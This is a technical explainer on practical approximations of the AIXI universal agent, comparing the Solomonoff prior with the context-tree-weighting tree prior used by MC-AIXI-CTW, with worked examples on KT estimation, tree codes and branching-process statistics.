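# State-count and tree-depth priors in practical approximations of universal agents

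## What is a universal agent, and what does a practical version have to replace?

A universal agent is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer could simulate, without knowing in advance which one it faces. The best-known example is AIXI, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment at once, gives more weight to those that a short program can reproduce, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the resulting average. No computer can carry out that calculation. Practical versions still average over possible explanations and favor simple ones, but they measure simplicity by something a computer can count, such as the contexts in a tree or the states in a model. Because these counts differ from program length, a practical agent starts with different expectations about the world than AIXI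 does.

### Actions, percepts and mixtures

In each cycle, an agent sends an action $a$ to its environment, which returns a percept $x$ consisting of an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. In the Tiger problem, for example, a standard test in reinforcement learning, the agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a pot of gold behind the other. It can open either door or listen. If it listens, it receives a reward of −1, and its observation is a report of the tiger's position that is correct with probability 0.85. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and the agent has no other information.

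*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) defines an environment as a rule $\rho$ that assigns a probability $\rho(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$ to every sequence of percepts $x_1 \dots x_n$, given the actions $a_1 \dots a_n$. The only restriction is that an action cannot change the probability of percepts that came before it. The definition covers environments with hidden variables, such as the tiger's position in the Tiger problem, and environments where the latest percept contains everything relevant to future percepts.

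Since the agent does not know which environment it is in, it predicts with a mixture. It starts from a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments, gives each candidate a positive prior weight $w_0^\rho$ (the weights sum to one), and averages:

$$\xi = \sum_{\rho \in \mathcal{M}} w_0^\rho \, \rho$$

The probability that $\xi$ assigns to a sequence of percepts is thus the weighted average of the probabilities that the candidates assign to it. To predict the next percept, the agent divides the probability that $\xi$ assigns to the sequence with that percept added by the probability it assigns to the sequence so far. By Bayes' rule, the result is a weighted average of the candidates' predictions. Each candidate's weight is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the percepts so far, rescaled so that the weights sum to one.

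For example, suppose the percepts are single bits and the class has two members, one that always gives a 1 probability 0.9 and one that always gives it 0.5. Both start with weight 1/2, so the mixture at first predicts a 1 with probability 0.70. After three 1s in a row, the first member has given the data probability 0.729 and the second 0.125. The mixture learns only by reweighting its members, here to about 0.85 and 0.15, which raises its probability of another 1 to 0.84.

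### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI takes the largest class of environments that programs can express and plans with the mixture over it. At time $t$ it picks

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \; \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{x_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{x_{t+m}} R(h) \sum_{\rho \in \mathcal{M}_U} 2^{-K(\rho)} \rho(h)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The history $h$ consists of the past followed by one possible future, and $\rho(h)$ is the probability that the environment $\rho$ gives to the percepts in $h$ when the agent takes the actions in $h$. The class $\mathcal{M}_U$ contains every computable environment and, for technical reasons, some that a computer can only approximate from below. The universal Turing machine $U$ is an idealised computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\rho)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $U$ that produces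 $\rho$. The weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$ is called the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed this way of predicting in 1964. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a million, and one with a 30-bit program starts with about one in a billion.

The innermost sum is therefore the mixture probability of $h$, whose past is fixed and whose future runs $m$ cycles beyond the present one. The factor $R(h)$ is the total reward in that future, from $r_t$ to $r_{t+m}$. The alternating operators in front are evaluated backwards from the horizon. At each future cycle the rule sums over percepts, which the environment determines, and maximises over actions, which the agent will choose. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the action that begins the best plan. The rule does not divide by the probability of the past, because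 that number is the same for every action and does not change which action is best. It also has no separate bonus for exploration. If listening at the door improves later choices, the later maximisations already include the improvement.

An older form of the same rule replaces the innermost sum with a sum of $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over every program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ that prints the right percepts when it receives the actions. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two forms agree up to a constant factor for sequence prediction. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI for any countable class and any positive prior, while the older, narrower sense of the name ties it to the Solomonoff prior.

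### How quickly a mixture learns

Hutter derived a bound on the prediction error of mixtures, and Veness and colleagues restate it with a full proof because it applies to practical agents too. Let $\mu$ be the true environment. For every number of cycles $n$ and every sequence of actions,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu \sum_{k=1}^{n} \sum_{x} \bigl(\mu_k(x) - \xi_k(x)\bigr)^2 \le \min_{\rho \in \mathcal{M}} \bigl\{ -\ln w_0^\rho + D_{1:n}(\mu \,\|\, \rho) \bigr\}$$

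Here $\mu_k(x)$ and $\xi_k(x)$ are the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\xi$ give to the percept $x$ in cycle $k$, given the history before it and the action just taken, and $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ is the average over the histories that $\mu$ produces. The left side is the squared difference between the true probability of each percept and the mixture's, averaged over these histories and summed over all $n$ cycles. On the right, $D_{1:n}(\mu \,\|\, \rho)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected value of $\ln(\mu/\rho)$ over the first $n$ percepts. It is zero when $\rho$ and $\mu$ agree and grows as they differ more.

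The proof has three steps. At each cycle, the squared gap is at most the divergence between the two predictions. These divergences add up to the divergence between $\mu$ and $\xi$ over the whole sequence. Because $\xi$ is a sum that contains the term $w_0^\rho \rho$, it is at least as large as that term, so using $\xi$ in place of $\rho$ adds at most $-\ln w_0^\rho$ to the divergence. This holds for any $\rho$ in the class, including the one that gives the lowest total.

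If the true environment $\mu$ is in the class, setting $\rho = \mu$ makes the divergence term zero and leaves only the prior term, $-\ln w_0^\mu$. Under the Solomonoff prior, $w_0^\mu = 2^{-K(\mu)}$, so this term equals $K(\mu) \ln 2$. The cumulative error of AIXI's predictions is therefore at most $K(\mu) \ln 2$ over any number of cycles.

For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, the limit on the sum is about 693. A cycle in which some percept's probability is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such cycles is at most about 69,300 in total. This guarantee is strong over the long run but weak for the first thousand cycles. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a prior with a worse bound may still predict better on a given stretch of data. The bound covers only predictions along the actions the agent takes, and AIXI need not learn what would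 have followed from other actions.

### Why the ideal cannot run

The first problem is that the sum over programs can't be computed exactly. Some programs run forever without printing the next percept, and no general procedure can tell them from programs that are merely slow (the halting problem). A computer can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell(q)}$ each time one of them prints the data seen so far. The running total rises towards the true value, but we can never tell how much is missing.

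*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how far AIXI and its components can be computed or approximated. The Solomonoff prior can be approximated from below but not computed. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two values of this prior, so the estimate can rise or fall as the approximations of both values increase, though it does settle in the limit. No procedure can produce successive guesses that always settle on the right action for AIXI. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and detecting an exact tie is harder than approximating either value. Leike and Hutter show that if the agent may take any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, a suitably defined version does have a procedure that converges, but there is no way to tell when it has come close enough.

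A second awkward property of Kolmogorov complexity is that it depends on the machine $U$. A program written for one universal machine will run on another if an interpreter is put in front of it, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every object. Theorists often ignore this constant because it does not grow with the data, but it can dominate when the agent's life is short. An interpreter of 1,000 bits can add another 693 to the error bound, as much as the whole bound for the environment in the example above. For predictions, the added error stays within that limit. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no such limit can hold for AIXI's actions, and that a badly chosen machine can make AIXI act badly.

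*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, a limit that real systems can only approach from below. Although Hutter, who proposed AIXI, is a co-author, the paper is measured about the theory's practical value. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not by itself explain how to build a modern combustion engine, and it grants that scalable algorithms remain elusive and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. It defines AIXI as optimal because AIXI collects the most reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior, though not the most in every environment. The prior is therefore part of the standard by which AIXI is optimal, so an agent with a different prior has a somewhat different objective, even if it computes everything else perfectly.

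### What a practical agent has to choose

Two parts of the decision rule need replacing. The first is the search through futures. With only 2 actions and 4 percepts, each cycle has 8 possible outcomes, so looking ten cycles ahead means considering $8^{10}$ sequences, about a billion. Veness and colleagues replace this search with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples futures and spends most of its samples on the promising ones. With enough samples, its value estimates converge to those of the full search. This replacement does not change the prior.

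The other part is the mixture, for which the designer chooses which models are in the class, how much weight each one gets, and what prior to put on the numerical parameters inside a model.

A practical version first has to replace AIXI's model class, which contains everything computable. Veness and colleagues use prediction suffix trees up to a fixed depth, which sort histories by their most recent bits and attach a next-bit probability to each leaf. If nothing in the class comes close to the true environment, the divergence term in the bound keeps growing, and no choice of weights can stop it.

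The weights enter the bound through $-\ln w_0^\rho$. The tree-based agent replaces $2^{-K}$ with a tree prior that decreases with the number of nodes. Veness and colleagues compare the two decision rules and conclude that both favor simpler models and differ mainly in the model class. This understates the change in the weights, because a large tree with a regular pattern has many nodes but can be printed by a short program.

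A tree determines which histories are grouped together, but not the probability at each leaf. The agent learns those probabilities with the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator, which after $a$ zeros and $b$ ones predicts a one with probability $(b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1)$. After three zeros and a single one, that is 0.3. The formula follows from a prior on the unknown probability $\theta$ with density proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$. AIXI has no counterpart to this choice, because each program in its class specifies its own probabilities. It therefore gives far more weight to a coin with bias 1/3 than to one whose bias takes fifty arbitrary digits to write down. The KT prior has no such preference for numbers that are easy to describe. In the bound, the loss from using the KT prior appears in the divergence term, which grows with the logarithm of $n$ while the agent is still learning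 the leaf probabilities.

Statisticians who work with context trees make the same distinctions. In *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors*, Paulichen and Freguglia (2026) fix a maximum depth, put one prior on the tree and another on the leaf probabilities given the tree, and average over the leaf probabilities. They also observe that the usual tree priors were designed for fast computation, which makes it hard to express a belief about the overall shape of the tree. Likewise, an agent's designer may choose a weighting because it makes the sum over models tractable, with no independent reason to think that small trees are more likely to describe the world.

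### Three measures of size

For a suffix tree, the natural count is the number of leaves, since each leaf is a context with its own probabilities to learn. Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian context trees*, give an example with three symbols and a memory of up to five steps. A full table would have $3^5 = 243$ contexts with two free parameters each, 486 in all. Their tree merges contexts that lead to the same predictions and has 13 leaves, hence 26 parameters. (The tree prior counts nodes in a slightly different way, but it too charges for branching.)

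For an automaton or a Markov decision process, the count is the number of states. A state holds everything the model retains of the past, so two histories that end in the same state lead to the same predictions from then on. The number of states a model needs depends on how efficiently it groups histories. In one of their proofs, Veness and colleagues turn an environment that depends only on the last $n$ cycles into a Markov decision process by making every possible block of $n$ action-percept pairs a state. With 2 actions, 4 percepts and $n = 3$, this gives 512 states, many of which may be redundant.

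Program length, the measure behind the Solomonoff prior, is the number of bits in the shortest description of the whole model, including both structure and parameters. For example, if each bit from a source repeats the one three places earlier with probability 0.9, a suffix tree needs 8 leaves, one for each pattern of the last three bits, and an automaton needs 8 states to remember the same patterns. A program needs an instruction to look three places back and the number 0.9. The number of bits this takes depends on the machine, and because $K$ is incomputable, the shortest known program gives only an upper bound.

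## How does context tree weighting average over so many trees?

Context tree weighting (CTW) predicts the next bit of a sequence by averaging over every prediction suffix tree up to a fixed depth. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) developed it for data compression, where a program that gives a sequence probability $P$ can store it in about $\log_2(1/P)$ bits. There are about $10^{181}$ trees at depth 10, but CTW computes the exact average by updating 11 nodes in one data structure for each new bit. This is possible because a tree's prior weight and the probability it gives to the data are both products with separate factors for separate branches.

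### Prediction suffix trees

A prediction suffix tree is a binary tree in which each leaf stores a probability that the next bit is a 1. To make a prediction, the algorithm starts at the root and takes the branch that matches the latest bit of the history, then the branch that matches the bit before it, and so on down to a leaf, whose probability it uses.

The example in Veness and colleagues has three leaves. If the history ends in 1, the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.1. If it ends in 10, the probability is 0.3, and if it ends in 00, it is 0.5. After 1110, for instance, the latest bit is 0 and the one before it is 1, so the probability is 0.3, and the two earlier 1s make no difference. (Veness and colleagues write contexts with the latest bit first, so their label for this leaf is 01.)

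Willems and colleagues use the same tree to find the probability of a longer sequence. Suppose the history ends in 010 and the next seven bits are 0110100. The first bit, a 0, has probability 0.7 under the leaf for 10. The history then ends in 00, so the second bit, a 1, has probability 0.5. Multiplying all seven probabilities gives about 0.0060.

Ron, Singer and Tishby (1996), in *The Power of Amnesia*, define these trees for any finite alphabet and credit Rissanen with introducing a slightly different form in 1983. They argue that the trees suit text and DNA because the amount of past that matters varies with the context, and a suffix tree can be deep on one branch and shallow on another. In their definition, internal nodes also carry probabilities, which are used at the start of a sequence, when the history is too short to reach a leaf. Veness and colleagues instead set aside the first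 few bits as an initial context and predict only the bits that follow.

### The KT estimator and its block probability

CTW learns the unknown leaf probabilities with the KT estimator, $(b+1/2)/(a+b+1)$. Multiplying its successive predictions gives the probability of a whole string, called its block probability. For the string 01, the first bit has probability 1/2 and the second has probability $(0+1/2)/(1+0+1) = 1/4$, so the block probability is 1/8. The string 10 gets 1/8 as well. Only the counts matter, so the block probability has the form

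$$P_{kt}(a,b) = \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^a\, \theta^b\, \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}\, d\theta$$

The integral averages the string's probability over all values of the leaf's parameter $\theta$, the chance of a one. The last factor is the KT prior, also known as the Jeffreys prior or the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. It puts more weight near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior does.

Willems and colleagues chose this prior because it limits the number of extra bits needed to learn $\theta$. On any string of $n$ bits, the KT estimator needs at most $\tfrac12 \log_2 n + 1$ more bits than the best fixed $\theta$ chosen in hindsight. A uniform prior can exceed this bound. For a string of 100 zeros, the best fixed value is $\theta = 0$, which needs no bits. The KT estimator gives the string probability 0.056 and needs about 4.1 bits, while a uniform prior gives it probability 1/101 and needs about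 6.7.

Each bit of the data falls in exactly one leaf, so the probability a tree assigns to the whole sequence is the product of the block probabilities at its leaves.

### A code for trees

The tree prior comes from a code that describes a tree's shape in bits. The code starts at the root, then covers everything below its first branch, then everything below its second, and treats each lower node in the same way. It uses a 1 for each node that branches and a 0 for each leaf shallower than the maximum depth $D$. A leaf at depth $D$ needs no bit, because a node there cannot branch.

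With $D = 3$, the three-leaf tree has the code 10100. The root branches (1), the node for histories ending in 1 is a leaf (0), the node for histories ending in 0 branches (1), and the two nodes under it are leaves (00). With $D = 2$, those last two leaves are at the maximum depth and need no symbol, so the code shortens to 101. The length of the code is

$$\Gamma_D(M) = \text{number of nodes in } M - \text{number of leaves of } M \text{ at depth } D$$

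A tree's prior weight depends on the maximum depth $D$ that the designer allows. The example tree has five nodes. At $D = 3$, none of its leaves is at maximum depth, so $\Gamma = 5$ and its weight is $2^{-5} = 1/32$. At $D = 2$, two leaves are at maximum depth, so $\Gamma = 3$ and the weight is $2^{-3} = 1/8$.

The tree weights sum to one for every maximum depth $D$. With $D = 0$ there is a single tree, with an empty code and weight 1. For a larger $D$, a tree is either a lone leaf, with code 0 and weight 1/2, or a root with two subtrees of maximum depth $D-1$. The weight of a branching tree is 1/2 times the product of its two subtrees' weights. If the weights for maximum depth $D-1$ sum to one, the branching trees have a total weight of $\tfrac12 \times 1 \times 1 = \tfrac12$, and adding the lone leaf brings the total to 1. At $D = 2$ there are five trees, one with weight 1/2 and four with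 weight 1/8.

Paulichen and Freguglia describe the same prior as a random process that grows a tree from the root, where each node branches or stops with probability 1/2 until the process reaches depth $D$. Kontoyiannis and colleagues generalize it by letting the stopping probability $\beta$ be any number between 0 and 1. For binary sequences, $\beta = 1/2$ gives back $2^{-\Gamma}$.

The number of trees follows from the same division into a lone leaf and a pair of subtrees. If there are $N$ trees of depth at most $D - 1$, there are $N^2 + 1$ of depth at most $D$. Starting from one tree at depth 0, this gives 2, 5, 26 and 677 trees for maximum depths 1 to 4, and about $1.4 \times 10^{181}$ for depth 10. (Paulichen and Freguglia state this rule too, but their value of about $10^{217}$ for depth 10 does not follow from it.) Veness and colleagues used a depth of 96 for several test problems,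 at which the number of trees has more than $10^{28}$ digits.

### The recursion

CTW keeps its data in a context tree, a complete binary tree of depth $D$ with one node for every string of up to $D$ bits. Node $s$ stores the number of zeros, $a_s$, and ones, $b_s$, that have followed histories ending in $s$. Its children, $0s$ and $1s$, extend the context one bit further into the past. The models CTW averages over are the prediction suffix trees of depth up to $D$. Each is a pruned version of the context tree, so the stored counts are enough to compute the probability of the data under any of them.

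Each node also gets a weighted probability $P_w^s$, computed from the bottom up:

$$P_w^s = \begin{cases} P_{kt}(a_s, b_s) & \text{if } s \text{ is at depth } D, \\[4pt] \tfrac12 P_{kt}(a_s, b_s) + \tfrac12 P_w^{0s}\, P_w^{1s} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first term in the lower line covers the case where $s$ is a leaf, so all the bits seen there share one probability. The second term covers the case where $s$ branches and each child accounts for its own portion of the bits.

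The weighted probability at the root equals the mixture over all trees, which is the sum over every tree $M$ of $2^{-\Gamma_D(M)}$ times the probability $M$ gives to the data. The proof starts at the deepest nodes and works up, showing that the weighted probability at each node is the mixture over all subtrees that could be rooted there.

At depth $D$ the only possible subtree is a single leaf. Its code is empty, so its weight is 1, and the mixture is just $P_{kt}(a_s, b_s)$. For a node higher up, we assume the claim holds for both of its children. One subtree at this node is the single leaf, with code 0 and weight 1/2, which contributes the first half of the formula. Every other subtree branches into a tree $M_0$ on one side and a tree $M_1$ on the other. Its code is a 1 followed by the codes of $M_0$ and $M_1$, so its weight is $\tfrac12 \cdot 2^{-\Gamma(M_0)} \cdot 2^{-\Gamma(M_1)}$. The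 probability it gives to the data is also a product of the probabilities that $M_0$ and $M_1$ give to the bits on their respective sides.

The mixture over the branching subtrees is therefore a sum over all pairs $(M_0, M_1)$, where each term is a factor that depends only on $M_0$ times a factor that depends only on $M_1$. By the distributive law, $\sum_i \sum_j u_i v_j = (\sum_i u_i)(\sum_j v_j)$, so the sum over pairs equals a sum over $M_0$ times a sum over $M_1$. By assumption, those sums are $P_w^{0s}$ and $P_w^{1s}$, which gives the second half of the formula.

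All of the reduction in computation comes from the distributive law. At depth 4, for example, 676 of the 677 trees branch at the root, one for each pair of subtrees from a set of 26. The recursion covers all 676 with a single multiplication, and it applies the same step at every level.

### A run by hand

In the history 010101 with $D = 2$, the first two bits, 01, serve as the initial context, leaving four bits to predict. Of these, both zeros follow 01 and both ones follow 10. The contexts 00 and 11 never occur.

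| Histories ending in | Zeros, ones | KT probability | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0, 2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 01 | 2, 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 11 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, 2 | 3/8 | ½ · 3/8 + ½ · (1 · 3/8) = 3/8 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 3/8 | ½ · 3/8 + ½ · (3/8 · 1) = 3/8 |
| anything (the root) | 2, 2 | 3/128 | ½ · 3/128 + ½ · (3/8 · 3/8) = 21/256 |

With only five trees, we can check the result directly. The tree with no branches has weight 1/2 and gives the data probability 3/128, which contributes 3/256. Each of the other four has weight 1/8 and gives the data probability 9/64, so together they contribute 18/256. The total is 21/256, as in the table.

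The data have reduced the weight of the tree with no branches from 1/2 to 3/21, or 1/7, and raised the weight of each of the other four from 1/8 to 3/14. These four weights remain equal because the trees differ only in whether they split off the contexts 00 and 11, and neither context appears in the data. For now, only the prior could give these four trees different weights, and at $D = 2$ it weights them equally.

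We can predict the next bit by adding a 0 to the sequence and recomputing the probabilities. The history ends in 01, so only the root and the nodes for 1 and 01 change. The nodes for 1 and 01 now each have three zeros and a weighted probability of 5/16. The root's KT probability becomes 3/256, and its weighted probability becomes $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{3}{256} + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac38 \cdot \tfrac{5}{16} = \tfrac{33}{512}$. Dividing this by the root's old weighted probability of 42/512 gives a probability of 11/14, or about 0.79, that the next bit is a 0. This lies between the 1/2 predicted by the tree with no branches and the 5/6 predicted by the other four trees.

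Willems and colleagues work through a larger case, the seven bits 0110100 after 010, with $D = 3$. The root value is 95/32,768, or about 0.0029. The three-leaf tree with its correct leaf probabilities gave the same bits a probability of about 0.0060. CTW starts without the tree's shape or leaf probabilities, and it loses only about one bit on this short sequence.

### What a step costs

Each new bit changes only the $D + 1$ nodes on the path from the root to the leaf that matches the current history. CTW therefore takes time proportional to $D$ per bit, while computing the mixture directly would take time of order $2^{2^D}$. After $T$ bits, the program has created at most $T(D+1)$ nodes, since it stores only contexts that have occurred. These figures ignore numerical precision. Willems and colleagues point out that in exact arithmetic the stored probabilities need more and more digits as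 the sequence grows. Kontoyiannis and colleagues still found the method fast enough to analyze about four million samples of neural activity with depths of up to 1,500.

Other weights can replace the two halves in the recursion. In one variant, Willems and colleagues let the weights vary with depth so that every tree has the same prior probability. With $D = 4$, the root's own KT probability then gets a weight of 1/677 instead of 1/2. The algorithm is just as fast, because the prior is still a product of separate choices at separate nodes.

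A prior based on the shortest description of a tree would not be a product of one factor for each subtree. If the two subtrees under a node are identical, a program can describe one and then copy it, so knowing the left subtree should make an identical right subtree much more likely. Without the product form, the distributive law would not apply. Paulichen and Freguglia note that statisticians who use priors without this recursive structure have had to use random sampling, which gives only approximate answers. The product form of the tree prior makes the calculation fast, but it also prevents the prior from giving extra weight to trees with repeated structure.

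### Averaging and choosing

An alternative to averaging is to pick one good tree. Ron and colleagues do this with an algorithm that starts from the root and adds a context when it appears often enough in the sample and some symbol is clearly more likely after it than after the next shorter context. A context may give the same predictions as its parent even though longer contexts beneath it do not, so the algorithm has to keep testing longer strings up to a maximum length. It discards rare strings to keep the search manageable. The user supplies the maximum length and an upper bound on the number of states in the source. For sources in the class they consider, the algorithm finds a tree of any desired accuracy, with high probability, from an amount of data that grows only polynomially.

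Willems and colleagues moved away from selection because earlier selection methods had tuning parameters that made no difference in the limit but could matter a great deal on sequences of realistic length. CTW has no threshold for adding a node, though the user must still set $D$. Not knowing the best tree $M$ in advance adds at most $\Gamma_D(M)$ bits, a bound set by the tree's prior weight, as in any mixture. This is exactly the number of bits needed to describe $M$ in advance and then use it alone.

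Ron and colleagues object that CTW is unsuitable for many applications because its output is not a suffix tree or an automaton. This matters to someone who wants to inspect the model, but not to an agent that needs only the probability of the next percept.

### From bits to percepts

An agent's history contains actions and percepts, which don't come as single bits, so Veness and colleagues encode each action, observation and reward in a fixed number of bits. In the Tiger problem, they use 2 bits for the action, 2 for the observation and 7 for the reward.

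The program must treat actions differently from percepts, because the agent chooses its own actions and doesn't need to predict them. When the agent acts, the program appends the action's bits to the history but leaves all the counts unchanged. When a percept arrives, the program processes it one bit at a time, updating the counts along the bit's path and then appending the bit to the history. Actions therefore affect predictions only by helping determine which leaf a percept bit falls in. The proof of the recursion still holds, and the root value is now the mixture probability of the percepts given the actions. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a shorter first account of the agent, uses this action-conditional version with a single context tree.

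In a single tree, the latest few bits often do not show what kind of bit comes next, so unrelated bits can share the same counts. For example, the first bit of an observation and the fifth bit of a reward may follow the same context. The longer paper by Veness and colleagues solves this with a factored version that keeps a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. The tree for the first bit has depth $D$, the tree for the second has depth $D + 1$, and so on, so each tree can use the same stretch of earlier history plus the bits of the current percept that are already known.

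For the Tiger problem, with $D = 96$, this means nine trees with depths from 96 to 104, which together look back about eight and a half cycles. Processing a percept updates 909 nodes. The model is now a combination of nine suffix trees, $M_1$ to $M_9$, and its prior weight is the product of their separate weights:

$$2^{-[\Gamma_{D_1}(M_1) + \cdots + \Gamma_{D_9}(M_9)]}$$

The penalties add up, so even the simplest combination, nine single-leaf trees, has a penalty of 9 bits, and using the three-leaf tree in every position has a penalty of 45. If two bits of the percept follow the same rule, the model incurs the penalty for that rule twice and has to learn its probabilities twice, whereas a program could define the rule once.

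### The complete agent

The resulting agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, repeatedly plans with the current mixture, takes an action (sometimes a random one, to explore), receives a percept and updates its context trees. The planner, a Monte Carlo tree search called $\rho$UCT, samples futures from the current mixture. When time runs out, it returns the action with the highest average total reward.

During each sampled future, the program updates the context trees with the imagined percepts, so that later steps of the plan use the predictions the agent would have at that point. It then reverses these updates to restore the trees. This takes time proportional to the depth of the trees and the length of the plan, regardless of how long the agent has been running.

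Leaving aside the random exploration and the sampling error, Veness and colleagues show that the agent follows AIXI's decision rule with only the innermost sum changed. For AIXI, that sum is $\sum_{\rho} 2^{-K(\rho)} \rho(h)$. For the practical agent, it is

$$\sum_{M_1, \dots, M_k} 2^{-[\Gamma_{D_1}(M_1) + \cdots + \Gamma_{D_k}(M_k)]} \, \Pr(h \mid M_1, \dots, M_k)$$

where $k$ is the number of bits in a percept and $\Pr(h \mid M_1, \dots, M_k)$ is the probability that a combination of trees gives to the percepts in $h$, given the actions.

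The sum now runs over combinations of trees of limited depth, and the probabilities at their leaves keep changing as the KT estimators process more data, so an environment that is a suffix tree with fixed probabilities is not strictly in the agent's class. Veness and colleagues show that the class contains a model close enough to it for the bound on a mixture's prediction error to remain useful.

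The exponent has also changed, from $K$ to a sum of code lengths, though both are description lengths in bits. Any tree code can be turned into a program by adding a fixed decoder, so for a given $D$ the shortest program for a tree's shape is at most a constant longer than $\Gamma_D(M)$. The program can also be far shorter than the code. With $D = 96$, a tree that branches everywhere down to depth 10 has 2,047 nodes and a 2,047-bit code, but a program for it can consist of little more than the instruction to keep branching and the number 10.

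## Which environments does the tree prior favour before any data arrive?

The tree prior gives half its weight to a single model, in which the next bit does not depend on the history, and divides the other half among the trees that branch. Each symbol of the tree code works like a fair coin toss that decides whether a node splits (1) or stops (0), and nodes at the maximum depth $D$ stop without a toss. A tree $M$ takes $\Gamma_D(M)$ tosses, so its weight is $2^{-\Gamma_D(M)}$.

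This is a branching process. A node that gets a toss has two children or none with equal probability, so it has one child on average. An average of one is the boundary between processes that die out quickly and those that can grow without limit, and this affects the sizes and depths of the trees.

### Size and depth

The size and depth figures below come from calculation using the prior's definition, not from a published source. A binary tree with $L$ leaves has $2L-1$ nodes, so if none of its leaves is at depth $D$, its weight is $2^{-(2L-1)}$. Each additional leaf divides the weight by four. But the number of trees with $L$ leaves is the Catalan number $\frac{1}{L}\binom{2L-2}{L-1}$, which grows with each additional leaf by a factor that approaches four as $L$ increases.

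| Leaves | Number of trees | Weight of each tree | Their total weight | Total weight of all larger trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 5/16 |
| 4 | 5 | 1/128 | 5/128 | 35/128 |
| 10 | 4,862 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0093 | 0.176 |
| 100 | 2.3 × 10⁵⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.00028 | 0.056 |

Any particular tree with 100 leaves therefore has almost no prior weight, but trees with more than 100 leaves together hold 5.6% of the prior. For large $L$, the share held by trees with more than $L$ leaves is about $1/\sqrt{\pi L}$, so quadrupling $L$ halves it. The table ignores the depth limit $D$, but this doesn't affect trees with at most $D$ leaves, because a tree needs at least $D+1$ leaves to reach depth $D$. With $D = 96$, the weights are exact up to 96 leaves.

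The chance $q_d$ that a tree reaches depth $d$ follows from a short recursion. The root has to split, and at least one of its two subtrees has to reach depth $d-1$. Hence

$$q_d = \tfrac12\bigl[1-(1-q_{d-1})^2\bigr] = q_{d-1} - \tfrac12 q_{d-1}^2, \qquad q_0 = 1$$

This gives 1/2, 3/8 and 39/128 for the first three depths. Each step raises $1/q_d$ by slightly more than 1/2, so $q_d$ eventually falls roughly as $2/d$. This approximation is crude at first, giving 0.2 at depth 10 when the exact value is 0.139, but it is close by depth 96, where the chance is just under 2%.

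These numbers describe one tree, but MC-AIXI-CTW uses a separate tree for each bit of the percept. The Tiger problem has nine trees, so the prior probability that no percept bit depends on the history is only 1/512. The probability that at least one tree reaches 96 bits back is about one in six. Under the prior, most trees are likely to be small, but there is a real chance that a few are very large.

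### Recent bits and old bits

Although deep trees are fairly common under the prior, a prediction rarely uses old bits. A tree of depth 10 may be deep on only one branch, and the current history probably leads down a different one. A prediction uses the bit $d$ places back only if all $d$ nodes on the path matching the current history split, which has probability $2^{-d}$. For $d = 10$, that is about one in a thousand, while the chance that the tree reaches depth 10 somewhere is 14%. On average, a tree drawn from the prior uses just under one bit of the history.

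For an agent, this adds up quickly, because each cycle takes many bits. In the Tiger problem, a cycle takes 11 bits. When the agent is about to predict the first bit of a percept, the two bits of the action it took three cycles earlier are 34 and 35 bits back. The trees that use either of those bits on a given history have a total prior weight of about one in 17 billion.

The penalty for using an old bit also depends on how often that bit matters. Suppose the next bit always depends on the bit $d$ places back. A suffix tree cannot skip the bits in between, so it has to split on all of them, and for $d < D$ the penalty is $2^{d+1}-1$ bits. This is 3 bits for $d=1$, 7 for $d=2$, and 2,047 for $d=10$. If the tenth-latest bit matters only when the nine after it were all 0, a single long branch is enough, and the tree has 11 leaves and a penalty of 21 bits. The prior therefore favours environments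 in which old events matter only in special circumstances over those in which they always matter.

Data change these weights, but not always in favour of longer contexts. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) gives an example with $D = 2$. Before any data, the weights are 1/2 for the root (no context), 1/4 for one bit of context and 1/4 for two bits. After eight bits of data, the weights for the next prediction are 0.667, 0.185 and 0.148.

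### The discount at the depth limit

The oldest bits that the tree can use are an exception to this pattern. When a node at depth $D-1$ splits, its two children are at the depth limit and need no tosses of their own. Splitting therefore takes one toss, the same as stopping, so the prior gives the larger and smaller trees equal weight. Anywhere higher up, replacing a leaf with a split and two leaves divides the tree's weight by four.

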